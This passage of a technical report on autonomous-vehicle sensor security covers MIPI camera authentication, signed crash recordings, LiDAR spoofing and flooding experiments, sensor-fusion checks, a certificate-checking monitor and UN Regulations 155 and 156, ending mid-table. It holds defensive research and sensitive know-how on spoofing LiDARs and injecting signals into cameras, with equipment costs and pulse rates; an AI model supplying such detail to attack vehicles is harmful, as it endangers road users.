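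Jang's prototype shows why a standard format helps. It sent tagged video to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. CSI-2 reserves some packet types for the user's own data, but the Raspberry Pi's receiver did not support them, so Jang had to label the tag as a packet of colour pixels and put a special byte in front so that modified software could find it.

The framework also has two sets of algorithms. Both use AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time with a key of 128 or 256 bits. The "efficiency" set is for sensors with limited hardware, typically below 2 Gbit/s, and provides only a MAC called AES-CMAC. It divides the data into 128-bit blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

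cᵢ = AES(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The last step also mixes in a second key, and its result is the tag. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the chip cannot work on several blocks of one message at once.

The "performance" set is for faster sensors with dedicated circuits. Its MAC, AES-GMAC, treats the blocks as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret value H:

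tag = (m₁Hⁿ + m₂Hⁿ⁻¹ + … + mₙH) ⊕ AES(N)

The chip can calculate these terms in parallel. The number N must never repeat under the same key, because two tags with the same N can give an attacker enough information to forge others. Using new keys at every start prevents such a repeat even if the camera's counter returns to zero.

The performance set can also encrypt the video with AES-CTR, which protects the privacy of passengers and the car's location. The video still needs the MAC, because an attacker without the key can flip a bit of the picture by flipping the same bit of the encrypted video.

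CSE also has ordinary safety checks, which MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists as an error-detecting code, a frame counter and a timeout. The camera adds these after the security tags, so the ECU can check for transmission faults before it checks for tampering. A frame that passes the error check but fails the MAC check is suspicious, because a random fault on the cable would normally make it fail both.

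The standard leaves the response to tampering to the system processor, according to onsemi (2023), a maker of image sensors. An attacker with access to the cable can corrupt one bit in every frame, and the ECU will then correctly reject them all. Rejecting forged or corrupted frames leaves the car without that camera's images, so it still needs a safe way to continue or stop. The MAC also does not protect against false light that enters the lens, since a genuine sensor tags whatever it records.

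### The cost of a tag in bandwidth and time

Consider a camera with 3840 × 2160 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second. Its video takes up

3840 × 2160 × 12 × 30 = 2,985,984,000 bits per second,

or about 3.0 Gbit/s. Assume that each tag has 128 bits. One tag for each of the 2,160 rows adds 128 × 2,160 × 30 bits per second, and one for each frame adds 128 × 30.

| Tags | Extra data | Share of the video | Time before the ECU can check a row |
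|---|---|---|---|
| One per row | 8.3 Mbit/s | 0.28% | About 15 microseconds |
| One per frame | 3.84 kbit/s | 0.00013% | Up to 33 milliseconds |

The times assume that the camera spreads the rows evenly over the frame interval, and SEP's headers would add somewhat more data.

With a single tag per frame, the ECU may have to wait 33 milliseconds to check the data, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 0.9 metres. Most of that wait would happen anyway, because the neural network usually needs the complete frame before it can start. The image signal processor can prepare the rows as they arrive, and the ECU can discard the result if the tag is wrong. The better argument for tagging every row is that one damaged bit then invalidates one row instead of the whole frame.

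Sending fewer tags hardly reduces the computation. The frame contains 777,600 blocks of 128 bits, so the sensor must process 23.3 million blocks a second in either case. It can reduce that number only by leaving part of the picture out of the MAC.

### What partial protection leaves open

The framework lets the level of protection change from frame to frame. At the highest level, the camera authenticates and encrypts the whole frame. At intermediate levels it authenticates only some of the data, and at the lowest it authenticates none of the image. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* (2023) mentions five such variants, some of which use "stride patterns", meaning that the MAC covers pieces of the image at regular intervals.

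Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who chair MIPI's security working group, explain in *Security framework protects automotive image sensor data* that less calculation means less heat in the sensor, which helps maintain image quality. It also saves power. These are better reasons than saving bandwidth, since full protection in the example above adds less than 0.3% to the video.

Partial protection lets an attacker change any data the MAC doesn't cover. For example, if the MAC covers only every fourth row, an attacker who knows the pattern can change the other 1,620 rows without invalidating any tag. If the image signal processor then shrinks the picture by keeping one row in four, and those rows are all unprotected, the attacker controls the entire picture that reaches the network. If it averages each group of four rows instead, the forged rows contribute three quarters of the result.

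Protecting only the most important region has a similar weakness. Traffic lights and overhead signs, for example, often appear against the sky, which an engineer might leave unprotected. Peri and Wool needed only 65 image rows for their red light.

A secret pattern that changed with every frame would be much stronger. If each row had an independent one-in-four chance of protection, a forgery of 65 complete rows would avoid every protected row with probability 0.75⁶⁵, or about eight in a billion. Only MIPI members can read the specifications, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether the actual patterns are this unpredictable.

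A camera that supports CSE 2.0 can still send video with no tags on the image, so a buyer should also ask how much of the data will be protected. Full integrity protection seems the sensible default for a safety-critical camera, and a carmaker that chooses less should be able to show which forgeries that choice would allow.

### Commands to the camera and a faster start

An attacker can also spoil the picture without altering the video data, by sending the camera false commands. The ECU sets the camera's exposure, frame rate and other options over a separate control channel, usually a two-wire connection called I2C. A false command could make the exposure so short that a pedestrian is too dark to see. The frame would still carry a valid tag, because the camera did record it.

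CCISE closes this gap by protecting the commands with MACs and optional encryption. MIPI had expected to finish it by the end of 2024 but released it in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. For more than a year, a carmaker that followed the published framework in full would still have had to find its own protection for the control channel.

The handshake also takes time, and a driver who starts the car and immediately reverses needs a picture quickly. MIPI Alliance therefore planned an optional mode with half as many handshake operations between power-on and protected video. Sensors could support both modes, and existing processors might need only new software. Version 1.1 of Camera Security and of the profiles was due in mid-2026. The full benefit also requires CSE 2.1 and a new specification, the CSE Exchange Format, which were due later that year.

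None of the four appears in MIPI Alliance's list of current specifications, although the list has entries as late as 17 September 2026. The list still shows version 1.0 for Camera Security and the profiles, and version 2.0 for CSE.

### Protecting each cable separately

Some systems protect each link separately. MACsec, an Ethernet standard, adds a MAC to each packet sent between neighbouring devices. If a camera's video passes through a switch, the switch checks the MAC, removes it and adds a new one for the next link. An attacker who controls the switch can change the picture before the new MAC is added, and the processor will receive the altered picture with a valid MAC. A hijacked ECU on the same network, like the one Peri and Wool assume, may also have valid MACsec keys for its own link.

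The same limit applies to the coaxial links in most cars, where a serialiser chip in the camera housing drives the cable and a deserialiser at the other end recovers the data. The makers of these chips could authenticate the data sent between the two chips. That would stop a device spliced into the cable, but not an HDMI adapter between the image sensor and the serialiser.

In the MIPI framework, the sensor creates the tag and the main processor checks it. The chips between them forward the tag without the key, so they cannot alter a protected row undetected. The arrangement also suits cars in which several cameras share a cable. Hawkes and Wietfeldt still want the ECU to authenticate the intermediate chips, since a substandard part can lose or delay frames even if it cannot forge them.

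Link protection is still useful because it works with image sensors that have no cryptographic circuits and covers other traffic on the same cable. A carmaker with older sensors could reasonably start with it. For a new design, protection from the sensor to the processor is better because the carmaker has fewer devices to trust.

### Sensors that support the framework

In October 2025, OMNIVISION, another maker of image sensors, announced the OX08D20, which explicitly supports CSE 2.0. The sensor is for cameras on the outside of cars. It has the same 3840 × 2160 pixels as the example above and can record 60 frames a second. The company planned samples for November 2025 and mass production for the last quarter of 2026, so few cars on the road are likely to have it yet.

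onsemi has had similar functions in selected sensors since 2018, well before the standard. They authenticate themselves with a certificate chain or a pre-shared key, add a MAC to the video and protect important settings with MACs. This shows that the method is practical in mass-produced chips. It does not mean that those sensors will work with a processor that follows the MIPI specifications.

The processor needs the matching functions. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) presents a ready-made circuit design from the chip-design company Synopsys that processor makers can build into their products. The design supports both sets of algorithms and up to 16 security configurations, so cameras on a shared link can have their own keys and levels of protection. A car benefits only if both the camera and the processor support the standard and the manufacturer has switched it on.

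### Why a valid tag does not convince an outsider

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and the manufacturer gives an investigator a recording of an empty road in which every frame has a valid MAC. The MACs prove very little to the investigator, because the ECU shares the camera's key and could have made a valid MAC for any other picture.

This does not matter while the car is moving, because the ECU did not make the tag itself and so can attribute it to the camera. But the investigator cannot tell which of the two made the tag, and the manufacturer wrote the ECU's software and may be liable for the crash.

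A session key is normally temporary, and once it is gone nobody can check the tags. If the ECU saves the key with the recording, anyone who can check the frames can also forge them.

A digital signature would avoid the problem, but the MIPI framework's two sets of algorithms provide only MACs for the video. MACs are enough for the ECU to trust the camera, although proving to anyone else that the video is authentic requires a further step.

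### *Signing Right Away* and signed pictures

Jang's design adds this step. It starts with protections much like MIPI's, then sends the video directly into a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the receiving processor. Software in the TEE checks and decrypts each frame, converts it to a format such as JPEG, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the TEE. The main operating system receives only the signed result.

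The signature comes with a manifest in the C2PA format, an open standard for recording the origin and editing history of a picture. The manifest contains a hash of the final pixels, so any later change is detectable. It also identifies the device, gives a time and place from trusted hardware, and records that the picture arrived over an authenticated link. It can include an attestation of the signing software.

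C2PA alone is not enough to authenticate video, because an ordinary app signs whatever pixels it receives. If a laptop feeds it false video through an HDMI adapter, the app gives that video a valid signature. Jang calls this "garbage in, gospel out." Poor storage of the signing key is just as damaging. The security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon cameras in 2010 and Nikon cameras in 2011, which defeated both companies' systems for authenticating photographs.

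Jang's prototype tested only part of the design. It connected a Sony camera module to the Raspberry Pi through an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Computing one CMAC tag for a 1920 × 1232-pixel frame took about ten million clock cycles. To process 30 frames a second, the circuit would have to run at 300 MHz or more, which was beyond its practical limits on that chip. Jang concludes that general-purpose FPGAs cannot authenticate and encrypt high-resolution video in real time, and that the design needs dedicated hardware.

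The measurement shows only that the prototype's circuit was slow. If the pixels had 10 bits each, the frame contained 184,800 blocks, and the circuit spent about 54 cycles on each block. A common AES circuit design needs about 11, which would lower the required clock speed to roughly 61 MHz, so a better circuit might have been fast enough on the same chip. But the larger camera in the bandwidth example would need about 257 MHz even with the better circuit, so Jang's preference for dedicated hardware is still sensible for cars.

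The rest of *Signing Right Away* is mostly a plan, which leaves signing the pictures, moving the work into a TEE and adapting it to commercial phone chips to later stages. As evidence that the approach is practical, Jang cites Truepic's system, which already signs photographs on phones with Qualcomm chips. A car is a harder case because it has several cameras that record continuously. One raw frame from the larger camera is 12.4 megabytes, and Jang gives no figures for the time or memory that processing inside the TEE would need.

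### Using signed frames after a crash

A car would first have to save the frames. The example camera alone produces 373 megabytes of raw video a second, or about 11 gigabytes in the last 30 seconds before a crash, so the recorder would almost certainly have to compress it. Compression changes the data, so the camera's original tags no longer match. The TEE would have to check the tags, compress the video and sign the result before any other software could access it, as Jang proposes for photographs.

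Instead of signing every frame separately, the TEE could combine the hashes of 30 frames and sign the result once a second. But a collision might cut the power before the last signature, leaving the investigator without a signature for the second that matters most. Either the TEE has to sign more often, or the recorder needs enough reserve power to finish signing. Surveillance cameras also need verifiable recordings, and in September 2026 the industry body ONVIF announced a near-final standard for signing their video, described in *ONVIF media signing add-on for IP security products*. A carmaker could probably borrow methods from it.

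Signatures on individual frames do not show that a recording is complete. If each signature also covers a frame counter, removing a section from the middle leaves a gap in the count. Somebody could still cut off the end without being detected, unless another device, such as the car's crash recorder, had stored the latest counter value.

The investigator also has to trust the signing key and the software that uses it. In Jang's design, the processor produces the signature, not the camera. If the carmaker's software in the TEE would sign any picture on request, the signature would be no more convincing than a MAC. The investigator would need an attestation of that software, an independent review of what it does, and a way to check whether the device's certificate has been revoked. Signing inside the image sensor would remove the need to trust the carmaker's software, but the sensor would get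 hotter, and the investigator would have to trust the sensor's manufacturer instead.

Even a complete and properly signed recording is evidence only of what the camera sent. To learn whether the neural network detected the pedestrian, the investigator would also need a proof of execution covering the cropped and scaled image the network received.

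## LiDAR spoofing and checks on the returning light

A MAC protects sensor data from the moment the sensor creates it, but an attacker can also tamper with the light before it reaches the sensor. LiDAR is especially vulnerable because it measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a pulse from another laser looks much like its own. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that such an attack requires no contact with the sensor and doesn't interfere with the digital measurement afterwards. A LiDAR that signs its data would therefore attach a valid signature to the false distance.

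### How a false pulse moves an object

A LiDAR fires a pulse in a known direction and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The light travels there and back, so the distance is

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. A reflection that arrives after 300 nanoseconds comes from a wall 45 metres away. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the LiDAR reports the wall at 30 metres. The 100 nanoseconds have moved it 15 metres nearer.

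The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud. An attacker can move each point only along the line of the beam, because the LiDAR takes the point's direction from where it aimed. The attacker can fake a car by pulling background points into the shape of one. To hide a real car, the attacker can push its points far into the distance, or move them so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards them as unreliable. Scattering the points at random also hides the car, because they no longer form its shape.

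To place false points precisely, an attacker must know when the LiDAR will fire. The attacker's device, called a spoofer, detects one pulse and uses the known scan pattern to predict the later ones. A simpler device that only sends a pulse back each time it receives one can't make an object appear nearer than the device, because its pulse arrives too late.

### Tests on old and new LiDARs

Early spoofing research relied almost entirely on one LiDAR, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine models, six of them newer. With better optics and electronics than earlier teams, they added more than 6,000 false points to the VLP-16's data from up to ten metres away, compared with about 200 in earlier attempts to create objects. Faking a car just ahead takes roughly 2,000 points, so the team could create a complete one, with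 errors of about 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres between frames.

The VLP-16 was the only model on which the attacker could choose the shape of the false object. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse moves two points to the same distance. The newer models vary the time between pulses or send coded pulses, so the attacker can no longer predict the timing or code that a false pulse must match.

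But an attacker can still flood the sensor with a million pulses a second, without trying to match the LiDAR's timing. In this attack, which the team calls high-frequency removal, almost every measurement in the affected area picks up a false pulse at a random moment.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points added | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 78% |
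| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 9,711 | 72% |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 25% |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 80% |
| XT32 | Coded pulses | 113 | 2% |

The percentages are for the angle that the attack reached. The Helios figure is low mainly because that sensor has an unusually tall field of view. In the middle of the field, where cars and pedestrians appear, flooding worked about as well as it did on the other models that lack coded pulses. The Ouster OS1-32 lost just 28 points, but only because the team had no laser diode for its unusual wavelength.

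Outdoors, flooding hid five real cars from the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software for more than ten seconds. The team then put the measured removal rates into a simulator, where a car running Apollo approached a stationary sedan at 40 km/h. When the attack started 18 to 20 metres from the sedan, the car hit the sedan in all ten trials with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios LiDARs, but never with the XT32.

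### Attacks on a moving car

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a spoofer they built to track a moving car. This is much closer to an attack on traffic than spoofing a stationary sensor from a few metres away. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by the light it emits, and a motor turns the attack lasers towards it. The parts cost about $2,300 and the laboratory equipment another $11,400. Most of the equipment cost was for a signal generator that a device costing a few hundred dollars could replace.

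On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The spoofer was ten metres from the pedestrian and began its attack when the car was about 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

Flooding the Horizon, a LiDAR with random timing, on a car travelling at 60 km/h hid the pedestrian in every frame between 30 and 70 metres and in 96% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame from 40 metres down to 10. The team gives the braking distance at that speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that relied on this LiDAR alone would probably have detected a pedestrian in its path too late to stop.

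The team also tried a faster version of the attack on the AT128, which uses coded pulses. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres, in 87% of frames between 30 and 40 metres, and in 50% between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% result is little evidence that the attack worked at that distance, because the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames there even without an attack. The team attributes the drop at close range to the spoofer, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses.

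Finally, the team attacked a small automated vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h. The collision is the most direct evidence that spoofing can cause a crash, but the speeds were low and the vehicle's LiDAR, a VLP-32c, has neither random timing nor coded pulses. The spoofer also needs a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height.

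### Random timing and coded pulses

Sensor makers introduced random timing and coded pulses to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with each other, and these measures also help protect against attackers. The Horizon, for example, fires its pulses at random intervals of 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds. An attacker who has to guess the timing can be wrong by up to 300 nanoseconds, which misplaces a fake point by up to 45 metres. Points meant to form the shape of a car are scattered as a result.

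Some detectors still report a car in that cloud. Sato and colleagues simulated a false car up to 14 metres ahead and tested five versions of the PointPillars detector, each trained on a different dataset. Random timing cut the attack's average success rate to 10% for the version trained on Apollo's data and 16% for the one trained on Waymo's. The rate stayed at 100% for the nuScenes version because it reports a car from as few as ten points. The same sensitivity makes it harder to hide a real car from that version. A carmaker therefore can't judge the protection from the sensor's data sheet alone, and retraining the detector can change how much protection there is.

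Random timing is still well worth using because it needs no extra laser power and doesn't reduce range. Its main weakness is flooding, which doesn't depend on timing.

Coded pulses make flooding harder. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, with an interval that varies between 250 and 450 nanoseconds, and apparently accepts a return only if the interval matches. The maker hasn't published the details. The sensor must tolerate a small timing error, T_α. If the attacker's pulses are T_A apart, the road-test team estimates the chance of a match as

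min(1, T_α/T_A).

For the XT32, they infer a tolerance of about 42 nanoseconds. At a million attack pulses a second, the interval between pulses, T_A, is 1,000 nanoseconds and the formula gives about 4%, reasonably close to the 2% in the table. At 24 million pulses a second, the interval is about equal to the tolerance, so some pair should always match.

A laser that fires this fast overheats, and its pulses become too weak to override the real reflection. Sato and colleagues therefore fire only while the LiDAR is scanning the object they want to hide. If that object fits within 20 degrees horizontally and vertically, the laser can stay off 97% of the time. Against stationary sensors, this method removed 96% of the XT32's points in the target area and all of the AT128's. Ordinary flooding had removed at most 20%.

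The code is weak because it is short. Intervals spread over 200 nanoseconds with a tolerance of 42 nanoseconds give only about five distinguishable values, fewer than the eight frame widths in Peri and Wool's camera defence. A longer code would need more pulses, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Each of N pulses in a measurement can therefore have only 1/N of the power, which reduces the range by a factor of about √N. Using four pulses instead of one would cut a 200-metre range to about 100 metres. Wavelengths around 1,550 nanometres are safer for the eye and would allow more power. Halving the tolerance would also help, because the attacker would have to fire twice as fast.

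*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing LiDAR perception under attack, assumes a roadside attacker who uses public scan patterns to inject thousands of points in object-like shapes. Judging by the earlier measurements, this attack is realistic against a LiDAR with predictable timing, but much less realistic against one with random timing.

### PyCRA and the silent sensor

PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, is a method for active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back. The sensor changes its own signal at random and checks that the response changes as physics predicts. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and extended it in 2016 in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*.

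The simplest change is to stop transmitting. Let y be the received signal and θ the highest level that ordinary noise should reach. The test then has three steps:

1. At a random moment, the sensor switches its transmitter off.
2. It waits for the last genuine echoes to die away.
3. It measures y and reports an attack if y > θ.

The attacker doesn't know when the silence will come and has to detect it before reacting. All physical equipment has some delay, which more computing power can't remove, so the false signal continues briefly after the real one stops. Shoukry and colleagues also add a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is barely stronger than the noise, so the attacker needs longer to detect a change.

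A LiDAR that occasionally skips a shot but still listens for returns should expose flooding quickly. To measure up to 150 metres, the sensor listens for 1,000 nanoseconds after each shot. A spoofer sending a million pulses a second would put about one false pulse into each skipped shot's listening period. If the LiDAR skipped one shot in 100 and the attack covered 5,000 shots per frame, the LiDAR would find about 50 unexplained pulses per frame. The test would also catch a spoofer that predicts the scan pattern, because the spoofer would respond to shots the LiDAR never fired.

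Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors, like those that measure wheel speed, and on radio tag readers. They name LiDAR as suitable but didn't test one, and a LiDAR on a busy road would have extra problems. Pulses from other cars' LiDARs would still arrive while it was silent, so a single unexpected pulse couldn't count as an attack. A spoofer that only answers pulses it receives would also fall silent, although it can only make fake objects appear farther away than itself.

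The most serious weakness of this check is that it misses an attack if the attacker's equipment stops transmitting before the sensor takes its first measurement in the silent period. This becomes easier as the car ages, because attackers can buy faster electronics every year and the sensor's speed is fixed when the car is built.

Detecting an attack also doesn't restore the lost points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a flooded point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. Its method therefore uses the full waveform, the record of received light from which the sensor normally calculates points. Until such methods are ready, a car that detects flooding can slow down, a simple precaution that Sato and colleagues recommend.

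### False points from the LiDAR's own light

Shoukry and colleagues assume in PyCRA that the object being measured is trustworthy, arguing that altering the surroundings would be impractical and easy to notice. However, *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an attack with an ordinary flat swinging mirror, which is inexpensive and not particularly conspicuous. A laser pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something else and returns by the same route, so the LiDAR records a false point in the direction of the mirror.

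The attack targets software that works out the sensor's position by matching successive point clouds. With the AT128 it caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres. Random timing and coded pulses don't help, because the light comes from the LiDAR itself and has the right timing and code. The false points disappear whenever the laser is off, so the silent test doesn't detect them.

Malware on the LiDAR itself can also avoid these checks by changing the measured distances after the sensor has checked the light. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware of this kind that a modulated signal can activate from a distance. Earlier attackers had to keep aiming at the sensor and transmitting.

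### Why cameras have the same problem

Ordinary cameras send out no light, so they have no signal of their own to randomise or switch off. Electromagnetic interference can also change a camera's picture without any light.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used radio waves to alter individual pixels. Each light-sensitive element collects electric charge, and the radio waves add more charge before the sensor measures it. The brightness becomes

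Y = α(C_l + C_m),

where α is the amplification, C_l the charge from light and C_m the attacker's addition. The sensor can't separate the two charges, so a MAC would cover the false brightness. The attacker can only brighten pixels, and without access to the camera's output can't control exactly where a pattern appears. CCD sensors are also rare in cars, which mostly use another type, CMOS.

CMOS cameras are vulnerable as well, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect attacks on them. Many sensors have permanently covered pixels that the camera uses as a reference for black. Light can't affect these pixels, so an unusually high value suggests interference. If an attacker has to alter r rows and has a probability p of escaping detection in each, the chance of escaping altogether is pʳ,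 assuming the rows are independent. With p = 0.9 and the 65 rows that Peri and Wool needed for a red light, that is about 0.1%.

Under the best conditions, the detector's false-alarm and miss rates were both 2.7%. If that false-alarm rate applied to every frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce nearly one false alarm a second, so a car would need a stricter threshold or agreement over several frames. The experiments used a Raspberry Pi camera with the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres away. The interference entered through the cable between the camera and the computer, so a MAC computed inside the sensor should also reveal the change. The covered pixels are more useful when a camera has no MAC, or when interference enters before the sensor computes one.

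Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two pictures and measuring how far it shifts between them. For example, with lenses 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 300 divided by the shift in pixels. A car 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. But if the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels fits equally well and puts it at 15 metres.

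The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that this weakness affects both conventional algorithms and AI models. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The team developed software changes that recognise repeated patterns, which is a suitable remedy because the images are authentic.

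### Comparing one sensor with another

A vehicle can guard against spoofing by comparing one sensor with another. A laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't change what the radar measures, and a picture on a screen appears flat in the LiDAR data. An attacker has to deceive both sensors consistently, which is harder.

A second LiDAR gives limited protection against spoofing. LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so carmakers tend to point them in different directions, and Sato and colleagues note that probably only one covers each part of the scene. A camera or radar is a better check, but the team considers current sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence because highly automated vehicles depend so heavily on LiDAR.

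An attacker can also exploit the second sensor's weaknesses. A single camera, for example, measures direction well but distance poorly. Gupta and Passerone describe the "frustum attack", which places false LiDAR points where they remain consistent with the camera image. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, false points 15 metres away in the same direction still match the image, and the software may conclude that the car is dangerously close. Researchers tested the attack on five models that combine cameras with LiDAR in three ways. Radar would be a better check here because it measures distance directly.

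The software also needs a rule for when two sensors disagree. If it accepts an obstacle reported by either sensor, an attacker can easily cause false braking. Requiring both to report the obstacle makes a real one easier to hide, because the attacker has to fool only one sensor. Neither rule is always safe in fast traffic, but slowing down gently while the sensors disagree is usually better than ignoring either one.

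### What a small monitor can check

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes a more systematic approach to such checks. The main driving software, which is too complex to verify, must submit a certificate for each action it proposes. The certificate contains the proposed action, signed sensor readings that support it, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. A small separate program, the monitor, checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

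Their main example is a car that wants to continue straight ahead in snow. The LiDAR detects snowflakes as well as obstacles, and the driving software removes the points that it believes are snow. The remaining points go into the certificate, and the monitor checks that:

- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach across the full width and height of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

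Each point is evidence that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the gaps are at most 20 centimetres, for example, an obstacle wider and taller than that would block at least one beam in the certificate. The reflection would then come from nearer than the stopping distance, and the first check would fail. A long thin obstacle could still fit between the beams.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that filters out the snow and builds the certificate has 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates for a clear path through the confetti. When they made the driving software mistake the cables for snow and remove them, the missing points left gaps, so the monitor did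 not let the car continue.

In another version, the certificate supports the position of the lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. An extended version also uses LiDAR data to confirm that the lines are on the ground, so lines on the back of a lorry should fail. Lines projected onto the road would still pass, because they are on the ground.

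The signatures are meant to stop the driving software from submitting fabricated evidence. Jackson and colleagues timed them but didn't include them in the working system. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret and more than 500 milliseconds with RSA, a common type of digital signature. A shared secret is fast enough, and no outsider needs to verify the signatures.

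The scheme still requires trust in the LiDAR itself. The small car carried a VLP-16, the only model on which Sato and colleagues could choose where false points appear. If an attacker makes an obstacle's points vanish, the resulting gap causes the monitor to stop the car. If the attacker instead moves the points beyond the stopping distance, the certificate contains correctly signed but false evidence that the road is clear, and the monitor accepts it.

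The outcome of flooding is less certain. At a million pulses a second, the false distances spread fairly evenly between 0 and 150 metres. With a stopping distance of 30 metres, four fifths of them would count as evidence of a clear path, and the driving software might remove the nearer ones as snow. Whether the certificate passes then depends on how many points remain and how large a gap the monitor allows.

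Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also take readings from its own sensor. A radar would work, since it could detect an obstacle when false LiDAR points show an empty road. The monitor would then need to assume only that at least one of the two sensors is reporting the real scene, which is a weaker assumption than trusting the LiDAR alone.

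## UN Regulation 156 and what counts as the approved model

Genuine sensor data still gives an unreliable result if the car processes it with an untested model. Carmakers can replace the perception model in cars already on the road by sending a software update over the mobile network, and UN Regulation 156 governs how they do this. The regulation is part of the type-approval system, in which an authority approves a design and the manufacturer must build every car of that type to match it.

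The regulation covers AI models, although it has no separate category for them. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original text, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction", which includes a network's weights. Changing a confidence threshold counts as an update, because the definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters.

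### What the manufacturer has to record

Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks and delivers updates. The certificate is valid for up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time. The manufacturer also signs a declaration that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained" (*UN Regulation No 156*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), but this declaration does not cover any individual car.

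The procedures must uniquely identify every version of the software in an approved system, along with the relevant hardware. For each version, the manufacturer stores "integrity validation data" for detecting errors or changes in a copy of the software. The definition allows either hashes or checksums, but the manufacturer should store a cryptographic hash because an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its checksum.

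The RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) links software to an approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation, so RX79SWIN identifies the software that matters for approval under Regulation 79, on steering. For every RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the versions and integrity data of all the relevant software before and after each update. An RXSWIN can cover several programs on several ECUs. A program such as a detector can also fall under more than one RXSWIN if it serves both emergency braking and lane-keeping, which have separate regulations.

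Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system or adds, changes or switches on a function, and whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle. For a perception model, the question about test results matters most, and the manufacturer answers it first. If the update leads to a new or extended approval, the RXSWIN must change. Otherwise it can stay the same.

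### What an inspector can read from the car

An inspector connects a reader to the car's diagnostic port. The car must return its RXSWINs in a standard way or, if it doesn't store them, the version numbers of its software. The manufacturer has to protect these numbers against unauthorised changes and tells the authority in confidence how it does so.

Somebody could replace the detector's weights without changing the RXSWIN, which is only a label, and an inspector would still read the correct number for lane-keeping. The manufacturer must be able to give the responsible authorities the register, which should contain the hash of the approved detector. But the regulation doesn't require the car to supply a hash of the detector it is running, so the inspector has nothing to compare with the register.

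The RXSWIN can also stay the same after a legitimate software change. If the manufacturer recompiles the detector with a newer compiler and decides that this doesn't affect the approval, cars with the old and new builds can return the same RXSWIN. The register should list both builds, but the RXSWIN doesn't show which one is in the car.

Everything else depends on the manufacturer's records, including the list of cars that should receive an update. Before issuing the update, the manufacturer must check that it is compatible with the "last known" configuration of those cars, which may be out of date if a workshop has since fitted a different ECU. If a wireless update fails, the regulation requires that the car can restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also have a way to tell the user whether a wireless update succeeded.

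### Tampering under Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155, on cyber security, requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to a vehicle type and protect it against them. An annex in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats that every assessment must consider, several of which directly concern perception, along with measures against them.

| Threat | Measure in the annex |
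|---|---|
| Fabricated or overwritten vehicle software | Control access to data and code |
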